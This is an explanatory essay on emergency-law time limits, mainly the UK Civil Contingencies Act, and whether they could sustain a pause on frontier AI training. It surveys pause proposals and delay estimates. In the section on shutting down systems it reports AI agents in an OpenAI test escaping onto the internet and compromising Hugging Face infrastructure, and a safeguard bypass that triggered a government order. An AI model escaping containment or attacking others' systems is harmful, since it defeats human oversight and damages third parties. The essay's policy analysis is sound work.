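# Time Limits in Emergency Law and a Lasting Pause on Frontier AI Training

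## Emergency powers, time limits and a pause on AI training

Emergency powers are legal powers that let a government act immediately against a grave threat, without first passing a new law. Most democratic constitutions provide for them, according to International IDEA's *Emergency Powers in Constitutions*, and they can allow a government to limit some constitutional rights and concentrate decisions in the central executive. But most measures taken under these powers expire after days, weeks or months unless the legislature extends them.

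Frontier training means training AI models at or beyond the current limit of capability, usually with very large amounts of computing power. A pause would stop it at every developer in a jurisdiction until a set date or until some condition holds. People who propose pauses ask for anything from several months to decades, and some name no end date. Emergency regulations under Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* expire after 30 days at most, and a pause would have to last much longer. A government might well be able to use a law of this kind to stop a training run quickly, but it is much less clear that it could use one to keep every developer stopped for years.

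On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, told the US Senate that AI is "a national emergency and demands immediate and bold action from Congress." Only the president can formally declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*), so the speech changed no law. Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). He wanted Congress to pass a bill, announced in September, that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill went to committee that month and has not moved since. Sanders will reintroduce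 it next year, according to *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* (Curi, 2026).

### What makes a power an emergency power

Ordinary legislation consists of statutes that the legislature passes through its normal or accelerated procedure. An emergency measure is a rule or order that the executive makes without that procedure, under a law reserved for emergencies. In *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law*, Alivizatos, Bílková and three colleagues (2020) define a state of emergency as a temporary situation in which the executive holds exceptional powers to overcome a fundamental threat to the country. All five were members of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. They also require that the powers in normal legislation be too weak to overcome the threat, a condition that matters a good deal for AI.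 The emergency must end once normal powers are sufficient again.

European constitutions vary widely in how much detail they give about these powers. Horváth, in *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions*, compared forty of them and found only two, those of Monaco and of Bosnia and Herzegovina, with no emergency provisions. Eleven others contain just a short or vague reference. Denmark's, for instance, lets the King issue provisional laws in an emergency when parliament cannot assemble, but does not define an emergency. Six have long, detailed provisions, including how long an emergency lasts and how to extend it. The comparison leaves out emergency regimes that exist only in statutes, such as France's *état d'urgence*, and the United Kingdom, which has no codified constitution.

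The British Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and the disruption of energy, money or communications. The emergency may have happened already, be under way or be "about to occur." If new rules are needed urgently, the monarch in Council can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do. A senior minister can make them instead if going through the Council would cause serious delay. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and override existing statutes, but they cannot ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create offences that carry more than three months in prison.

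Read literally, the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 are wide enough to allow a halt order, a binding government instruction to stop a training run, a model or a data centre. Nobody knows how such an order would work in practice. No British government has ever used these powers, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026).

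A standing power, by contrast, sits in an ordinary statute, and an authority can use it whenever its conditions are met, without a declaration of emergency. Britain's Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, for example, allows regulations against an infection that presents or could present significant harm to human health, according to the Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus*. The Cabinet Office reports that governments typically use statutes like this, each written for a particular subject, because Parliament has already checked that the powers are proportionate to the situation they cover and the people subject to them know them in advance. It calls these statutes "sector-specific emergency legislation," so a power described as "emergency" can still be a standing power. Standing powers can also carry time limits, but the legislature has chosen those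 limits with the particular danger in mind.

The United States has no such statute for AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) finds that Congress has enacted no federal regime for halting AI systems, that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI does not say who may order a halt, and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose. A president who wanted to stop frontier training now would therefore have to rely on a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

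### Why emergency measures expire

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless someone acts to keep it. Renewal means keeping the measure in force past that date, whether the government extends the old measure or makes a new one in the same terms. Many systems also require an approval vote, so an emergency measure ends unless the legislature votes for it.

These devices change what happens when the legislature does nothing. If a government could ban an activity by decree with no deadline, opponents would have to assemble a majority to end the ban, and a busy or divided legislature might never get round to it. With a deadline, the ban ends unless the government assembles a majority to extend it. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, Parliament can revoke emergency regulations whenever both Houses agree, and the regulations also lapse automatically.

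Even if the executive was right to act first, there are reasons to make it go back to the legislature. Alivizatos and colleagues argue that rules which significantly restrict the freedom of large groups need the consent of elected representatives, and that the debate, as well as the vote, helps make those rules legitimate. There is also a practical reason, which is that some countries put bills through expert legal review before they become law, and these checks tend not to apply to government ordinances. A minister who bans frontier training overnight has to decide which models count, above what amount of computing power, and with what exceptions for safety research, and is likely to make mistakes. Alivizatos and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the government acts first, then puts its ordinances before the legislature within a fixed number of days, and the legislature can reject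 single provisions.

The other purpose of a time limit is to stop the exception from becoming the rule. The Venice Commission argued, in its opinion on the decrees Turkey issued after the failed coup of July 2016, that the longer a situation persists, the weaker the case for calling it exceptional and keeping it outside the normal law. Human rights treaties allow states to derogate from some of their obligations, or formally suspend them, in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far and for as long as the situation strictly requires. Time limits remain part of the current European standard. According to the Ombudsman of Malta's summary, *Rule of law*, the Commission's updated Rule of Law Checklist includes whether emergency powers are subject to strict safeguards and time limits.

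Horváth opens with an old argument against time limits, Alexander Hamilton's claim in *The Federalist* that the dangers to a nation are infinite, so "no constitutional shackles can wisely be imposed" on the power to meet them. A fixed deadline applies whether or not the danger has passed. This is a real drawback, and defenders of time limits answer it with renewal, which lets the government continue if it comes back and makes its case.

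They are much less willing to accept a measure that runs until the danger is over. Alivizatos and colleagues write that emergency declarations with no specific time limit, including those that end only once the exceptional situation is overcome, "should not be considered as lawful." Their report is a set of reflections and is not binding, but it conflicts with the way many people imagine an AI pause. A pause "until a regulator has set safety rules" has an end condition, meaning that it ends when something happens rather than on a set date. A legislature can write an end condition into a statute, but in the view of these five authors, an executive cannot lawfully declare an emergency that has an end condition and no time limit.

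### Shutting down a system and pausing a field

People use "stopping AI" to mean either shutting down a particular system because it is causing harm or seems about to, or stopping frontier training throughout a jurisdiction before the harm occurs. Perez similarly distinguishes halting a system already in operation from pacing the development of capabilities, and argues that a slower pace would not remove the need for halts.

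Two episodes that Perez describes from the summer of 2026 show how short the first kind of stop can be. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, after someone had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a filter that blocked the bypass, and by 1 July, 19 days after the order, the public model was available worldwide again. Anthropic objected that no harm had been shown, so even this stop was partly preventive. In July, some 1,200 AI agents in an internal OpenAI test escaped onto the open internet, and about 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion before anyone knew its source, and OpenAI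 traced it to its own agents four days later.

A 30-day limit would have been no obstacle in either case, and the length of an order tends to matter little in AI incidents. Perez had two language models code 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, agentic systems, which act in the world with some independence, mostly lacked the technical capacity to be halted. For harms to information, the economy or society, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional.

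For a pause on AI training, the main problem is how long an emergency order lasts. Under the UK's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the lapse of emergency regulations does not affect anything already done under them. This works well after an incident, because the dangerous system is by then offline or repaired, and the end of the order does not bring the fault back. A training ban has no such lasting effect, because it only stops people from doing something, and they may lawfully start again once it lapses. To cover a single year under the Act, ministers would need thirteen consecutive sets of regulations, each approved by both Houses of Parliament, and losing one vote would end the pause.

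A pause is also harder to justify when its deadline arrives. An official who has shut down a malfunctioning system can point to the malfunction. A pause relies on a forecast to restrict many firms that have caused no harm so far, and if it works, there will be no disaster to show the legislature. Critics of a pause can fairly reply that this is when a deadline is useful, because a short limit reduces the damage if the forecast was wrong.

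A response to an event can also turn into a preventive pause. A government might halt one model after an incident, discover that nobody understands the cause, and extend the order to all frontier training until somebody does. This could happen without anyone reconsidering whether emergency law is still appropriate.

### Three views of what emergency law can do

On the most permissive view, a government can keep emergency measures in force for as long as it needs them, provided it renews them each time they expire. The texts give this view some support. The *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* expressly leaves ministers free to make new regulations when the old ones lapse, and Alivizatos and colleagues accept that a state may prolong an emergency while the exceptional situation lasts, if parliament approves first. Indefinite renewal depends on a majority voting for it each time, and on courts continuing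 to agree that there is an emergency.

A more modest view is that emergency powers should hold developers in place only until the legislature passes a dedicated law. The official inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 had something similar in mind for pandemics. According to the Cabinet Office, it recommended a review of whether the 2004 Act could serve as an interim framework in the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament passes more specific legislation. The Cabinet Office describes emergency regulations as "at most" a temporary legislative solution. This works only if the legislature passes that law in time. The Sanders bill has been in committee for about three months, three times as long as a British emergency regulation lasts. Legislators would presumably act faster in a real emergency, but they can agree on the danger and still disagree about the statute.

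The sceptical view is that emergency law is the wrong tool even at the start of a pause. The British government's crisis manual, *The Amber Book*, calls emergency regulations a last resort for when existing legislation is insufficient, and the Cabinet Office warns planners not to assume that they will be available. Alivizatos and colleagues would reserve emergency rule for exceptional, short-term threats and exclude dangers that are endemic to modern societies, though they admit that nobody can draw this line in the abstract. A training run about to produce a dangerous model looks like an exceptional threat. The general risk from advanced AI, which will last as long as people know how to build it, looks more like an endemic one, and a legislature that can see it coming has time to create a standing power. But Alivizatos and colleagues also worry that ordinary statutes flexible enough to cover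 every extreme measure can themselves bring about a long-lasting or even permanent emergency.

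## How long a pause would have to last, and what an early end would undo

The well-known pause proposals that name a length ask for between six months and twenty years, far longer than a 30-day emergency regulation would last. How much the difference matters depends on what happens after a pause ends too soon, particularly how quickly developers could make up the lost time.

### What the proposals ask for

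In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, asked every AI laboratory to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The signatories wanted laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly, but the laboratories did not stop and no government imposed one.

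In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the campaign group ControlAI called on countries to pass twenty-year bans on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. That would leave time to set up international oversight and develop a science of controlling such systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement that calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports building it.

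The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, proposes a staged plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). It begins with an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. A short-term pause comes later, then a long-term moratorium, which would be planned during the pause. The full halt would be worldwide and would last until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without risking catastrophe. Barnett and Scher think this could take decades of research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would slow development rather than stop it, and plans to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

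These proposals also differ in what they would stop. The 2023 letter set its ceiling at the best model of the day, which would now forbid nearly every serious training run. A ban on superintelligence would allow much frontier training, at least until a regulator decides that a particular run might lead to superintelligence. The narrower ban forbids less, so a legislature might find it easier to keep for twenty years, but it depends much more on the regulator's judgment.

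### A date or a condition

A calendar end is a date fixed in advance, like the end of the six months in the 2023 letter. Developers and investors know when it will come, and nobody has to judge whether it has arrived. But the pause ends on that date whether or not anyone has done the work it was for. An end condition ties the end of the pause to that work, but somebody has to decide when the condition is met, and the firms waiting for the decision will have a great deal of money at stake.

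If a pause ends on a date, a firm can resume training just by waiting, whereas an end condition gives it a reason to fund the safety research that would satisfy the condition, but also to look for an easy way to pass the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recently proposed a limit with an end condition, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models that score better than a set limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone." In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would be good but prefer other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

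A company can also attach a condition to its own pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends plans in which one company stops training first and resumes if its rivals do not follow. Irving concedes that such a promise is not obviously easier to get than a plain pause, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' responses, which companies tend not to do.

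A rule can combine a date with a condition. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) sketches one that would bar developers from using a new model internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after they register it with an auditor. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90 as problems become harder to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one model early to deal with a specific incident, and a standards or legislative body would then confirm or revoke the release within a set time. Emergency law also puts action before review, but here the emergency power loosens a restriction.

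### What the time is for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the 2023 proposal made little sense when it appeared, because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment, meaning whether AI systems reliably do what people intend, to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra "year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

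Others think alignment needs much longer. Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the field is more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the safety research, and that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Barnett and Scher's figure, decades, is longer still. These are all expert guesses about how hard an unsolved problem is, and they differ by a factor of ten or more, which is a reason to be wary of any fixed date.

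Alignment is only part of the work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes the ability to build AI safely from the abilities to measure its risks and to hold development back when necessary. A pause uses the third to gain time for the other two, but the ability to hold back also takes work. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe what a lasting pause would require: written limits on computing power, ways to stop firms from breaking them, and independent checks on compliance. Their tools include a global registry of AI chips, identity checks on people who buy computing power, and chips that refuse to exceed a set amount of computation. They do not assume that the technology or the institutions are ready, and the hardware changes still need research. A government that ordered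 a pause tomorrow could therefore not yet fully check compliance.

New institutions take time to build, even when politicians agree they are needed. Congress took about eight months after Enron's collapse to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting, which was quick, and regulators usually still have to write detailed rules after a law passes. An international agreement may take longer. Lifland thinks one is probably necessary, because the United States is nowhere near far enough ahead of China to slow down for many years on its own. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time for the negotiation and partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The first pause in this plan is therefore a temporary measure,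 and its length depends on a foreign government.

### The companies' own slowdown

Some AI company employees also want the means to slow down. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then advance faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories write that society "may need the option to buy time," and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI development, but they do not ask anyone to stop.

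*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed in a jurisdiction. A pause is one way to do this, and a speed limit is another. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) compares pacing to "flattening the curve" in a pandemic but complains that no one knows what the word means in practice.

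Amodei took up the term "pacing" in his September essay. He had become convinced that AI companies must slow down, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate globally. But he stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

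Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, is firmer on this point. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay outlines a law that would let government block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

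In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic delayed it mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

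Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 kilometres an hour instead of 90, when the driver ought to stop. He now thinks 85 would be a fairer number than 50. He supposes, optimistically, that once self-improvement takes off, Anthropic's models will need six more generations to reach the level of capability he has in mind. The waits would then add up to 84 days.

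### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland reports that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays the pretraining run but continues its research and development. Staff and existing models can still test ideas, write code and prepare the next run, so most of the work that leads to better models continues. AI now does a lot of this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Based on this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace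 a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They published the forecast in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

Waiting periods do better in the same kind of model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones.

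| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
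| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |

A waiting period applies to each new model and slows the process by which models help build better ones, so the total delay can exceed the wait itself. Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day version starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and his figures for it are medians of very wide distributions. Gould and Bostock still think Amodei's proposals would fall well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Research would continue during each wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

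Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. A six-week delay may erase much of Anthropic's lead over a competitor and still hardly change when somebody builds a dangerous model. The effect on that timing matters more to a government. But the estimate of it is based on one company's partial delay, so it is little help in predicting what a compulsory halt at every developer would achieve.

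### When a halt ends early

Suppose a firm's training run needs 90 days and a halt order arrives on day 60. Developers save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights, at intervals during training, so the firm loses only the work done since the last one. If the order lapses after 30 days, the firm loads the checkpoint, trains for another 30 days on the same chips and finishes a month late. If it has meanwhile found enough extra chips to double its speed, it trains for only 15 more days and finishes half a month late.

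After a longer halt, the most the firm can save on that run is the 30 days of training that remained. It can recover far more by skipping the run. During a six-month halt, a firm might take delivery of new chips, collect data and test better training methods on small models. When the halt ended, it could abandon the old checkpoint and start on the larger model it had planned to train next. People who write about pauses call such a stock of unused improvements an overhang. annawang cites the build-up of an algorithmic overhang as a reason to restrict the use of new models rather than their training.

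If a share *f* of normal progress continues during a pause of length *T*, the delay that remains after developers catch up is about (1 − *f*) × *T*. A one-year pause during which three-quarters of progress continues therefore leaves a delay of three months. The AI Futures Project estimates that between 93 and 95 percent of the six weeks is lost this way. A halt on all frontier training would presumably lose a smaller share of its length, since even research with small models eventually needs large runs to confirm what works. However, nobody can know *f* in advance.

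Better algorithms also weaken a pause while it is in force. A government would probably define frontier training by the amount of computing power used. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that as methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so any fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. They suggest that an expert panel revise the limit regularly, and note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. A threshold in a halt order would also need regular revision.

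How long firms expect a halt to last affects what they do from the first day. A firm that expects training to resume in 30 days has good reason to keep its team together, keep its data ready and keep paying for its data centres. If it expects a ten-year ban, it will probably move people to other projects and cancel chip orders. So a series of short orders could delay AI less than a single order of the same total length, unless developers are convinced that each order will lead to another. Irving proposes that a pausing company move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. This makes a pause much easier for a company to accept, but it also makes it easier to move those researchers back to capabilities work.

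One reply to the catch-up argument is that work done during a pause can outlast it. If Anthropic uses its six weeks to make its model weights harder to steal, they will stay harder to steal afterwards. A second is that a government can stop more than training. One version of Irving's pause covers small-scale research on capabilities as well as large runs, and the AI Futures Project favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Both would reduce *f*, though a small experiment is far harder for an inspector to spot than a data centre running a single job for months. A third is that restrictions need not all end on the same day. A pause could give way to a waiting period or a speed limit, so that developers could use their stored-up improvements only gradually.

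In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues against a pause on the grounds that AI progress depends on a self-reinforcing cycle of investment and that markets are easily spooked. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter," after which only the slow improvement of computer chips would drive AI forward. If that is right, developers would not catch up quickly after a pause, so critics cannot fairly predict both a rapid catch-up and an AI winter for the same pause. They could consistently say that a short pause achieves little because the money stays, while a long one does lasting damage because the money leaves. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the fear of lasting damage overblown. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable, so the risk that development would not resume for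 an extremely long time is low.

If a halt ends early and developers catch up to where they would have been without it, society could still be worse off, because capabilities that would have arrived over a year might arrive within a few months. That would leave less time to study each generation of models before the next. How serious this is depends on what safety researchers accomplished during the halt.

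### The case for a shorter pause

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to measure the harm done by delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. Some 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that superintelligence might cure. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligent medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

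The break-even risk is so high because the calculation assumes 1,400 years of life. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be one in three. The calculation also compares building superintelligence with never building it, whereas most pause proposals would only delay it.

In Bostrom's second model, each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but people also die while they wait. With 40 years of life left on average, the yearly risk of death is about 2.5 percent, so another year is worth waiting only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly two percentage points or more. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is a little over three years. With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is about seven years. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work removes only a twentieth of the remaining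 risk each year, waiting is not worth it. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He notes that his earlier work showed very long delays can be right in theory if future generations count too, because extinction would deprive them of everything. Many supporters of a long pause reason this way, so they can accept his arithmetic but reject his conclusion. Still, even his argument, which is meant to show the harm of waiting, often supports waiting several years, far longer than a typical emergency measure is designed to last.

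The other main objection is that if the leading companies paused now, the trailing ones would catch up and take greater risks. Nicholas Decker (2026) makes this argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a blog post that an AI company sponsored. Decker thinks the leaders need their advantage to afford costly precautions. A pause that binds every developer in a country would stop domestic rivals from catching up, but not foreign ones. If Amodei is right about a 6-to-12-month lead over China, a one-year US pause could use it up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in their August post that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese developers would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The US would still lose some of its lead, and the AI Futures Project still wants an international agreement for a slowdown of many years.

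Bostrom's preferred strategy for many settings of his model is "swift to harbor, slow to berth," in which developers move quickly to advanced AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. A pause at that point could be worth more than a longer one years earlier, because researchers would be testing the system that worries them. Amodei's remark about bacteria supports this view. The writer Scott Alexander wants to keep a similar plan available to individual companies, in which the careful ones build as large a lead as they can, work on safety, and release their model just before less careful rivals overtake them. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) objects that this is functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for racing, since in both, the good side accelerates so that it will have room to be good later.

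A late pause also requires someone to recognise the right moment and have the power to act on it. Bostrom himself warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Barnett and Scher want governments to build the ability to halt AI development well before they need it, but there may be little time left to do so. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) thinks superintelligence may arrive in early 2028, and that in many scenarios avoiding catastrophe would take a pause or very aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months. If so, even a late pause would have to begin soon, and a government that wanted one would probably have to start it under existing laws.

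## The first time limit and the first parliamentary vote

In Britain that existing law would be the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Suppose on Monday 1 March 2027 the Home Secretary decides a training run is about to produce a dangerous model, and makes emergency regulations that ban frontier training throughout the United Kingdom. Most of the largest training runs take place in other countries, but the Act is a good example because its timetable is clear.

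The regulations must begin with a statement in which the minister describes the emergency and declares that the rules are urgently needed, proportionate to the danger and compatible with human rights. They must also provide for an emergency coordinator in each of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and in every English region they cover, though coordinators would be more useful in a flood than in a pause on AI training. The minister must first consult the devolved administrations but can skip this if the matter is urgent, and the regulations are valid even without consultation.

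### Two deadlines in one month

Under section 26 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, emergency regulations lapse at the end of 30 days, counting the day the minister makes them. Here that means the end of Tuesday 30 March. The minister can choose an earlier date but not a later one.

Section 27 adds an earlier deadline. The minister must formally present, or "lay", the regulations before Parliament "as soon as is reasonably practicable." They lapse at the end of the seven days that begin with the day of laying, unless both Houses vote to approve them by then. If the minister lays the regulations on Tuesday 2 March, the Commons and the Lords have until the end of Monday 8 March, which is four or five ordinary working days after excluding the weekend.

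If either House votes against the ban or does not vote, the ban lapses that night and developers can lawfully start training again on Tuesday morning. If both Houses approve it, it continues for another 22 days, to 30 March, and approval does not change that date. Ministers can make new regulations even after a defeat.

The seven days run from when the minister lays the regulations before Parliament, so laying them late gains a little time. If the minister waits until Thursday 4 March, Parliament's deadline moves to Wednesday 10 March. But the 30 days run from when the minister makes the regulations, so the delay cannot extend the ban beyond 30 March.

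Approval also makes the ban harder to stop. Until both Houses have approved it, either one can end it by doing nothing. Afterwards, under section 27 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, both Houses must pass a resolution to end it early. Suppose that on 15 March the developer publishes test results that persuade the Lords, but not the Commons, that the model was harmless. The Lords can no longer stop the ban alone, although they could have a week earlier.

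The two Houses can also amend the regulations if both agree. They might exempt safety research, or narrow a ban on all frontier training to the one run that prompted it. This power is unusual, because Parliament can normally only accept or reject regulations that ministers make. It is useful when officials may have drafted the rules overnight. Unless the resolutions name another time, an amendment or a termination takes effect at the start of the day after the second House passes it.

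### When Parliament is not sitting

Section 28 covers regulations that a minister makes during a recess or during prorogation, the formal break between two sessions of Parliament. If the minister makes the regulations on Monday 2 August 2027 and the Houses are not due back until September, the Speaker of each House must arrange for it to meet by Friday 6 August, within five days counting the Monday. During prorogation, the monarch must summon Parliament by proclamation to meet within the same period. If the minister lays the regulations before Parliament on the Friday, the ban can run without Parliament's approval until the end of 12 August, eleven days in all.

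The section does not mention dissolution, which ends a Parliament before a general election and leaves no House of Commons for about five weeks. On a literal reading, the minister could not lay the regulations before Parliament during that time, the seven days would not begin, and a ban made just after dissolution could last its full 30 days without a vote. Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) covers this case by requiring Parliament to meet at the earliest opportunity if the government declares an emergency while the Canadian House of Commons is dissolved.

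### What a lapse leaves in place

A ban has few lasting effects once it lapses, but British emergency regulations can also authorise officials to confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation, and a lapse does not reverse those actions. In the earlier example, a 30-day halt order interrupts a 90-day training run on day 60. If officials have destroyed every checkpoint, the developer must start again and finishes three months late instead of one.

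A minister who expects to lose the next vote therefore has some reason to prefer destruction to a ban. But destruction would be far harder to defend as proportionate, because nobody can undo it if the fear turns out to be mistaken. It would also fail if the developer had kept a copy elsewhere.

Laws differ on whether the authorities can still punish violations after the emergency ends. The US National Emergencies Act (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*) preserves penalties already incurred and proceedings under way. Spain's law on states of emergency (BOE, *Ley Orgánica 4/1981, de 1 de junio*, 1981) ends emergency measures and the emergency powers to punish, but sanctions that have become final still stand. A developer that broke a Spanish order in the week before it expired might escape any penalty that depended on those powers, though ordinary criminal law would still apply.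 The British Act has no express rule on late prosecutions, but courts would probably allow them under the general law on expired legislation.

### The penalty ceiling

Emergency regulations can make it an offence to break their rules, disobey a direction given under them or obstruct an official. Section 23 limits the punishment to three months in prison and a fine of "level 5 on the standard scale," the top band for minor offences. Only the lower criminal courts can try these offences. A level 5 fine is at most £5,000 in Scotland and Northern Ireland. In England and Wales, a 2015 change to sentencing law removed that limit for most offences in the band, so magistrates could probably impose a fine of any size.

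This might be enough for a few weeks, mainly because large companies seldom defy a government openly. Anthropic, for instance, obeyed the US Commerce Department's order of June 2026 despite objecting to it. The prison term would matter more to staff than to their employer, since an engineer who restarted a forbidden run at the company's request would risk three months in prison and a criminal record.

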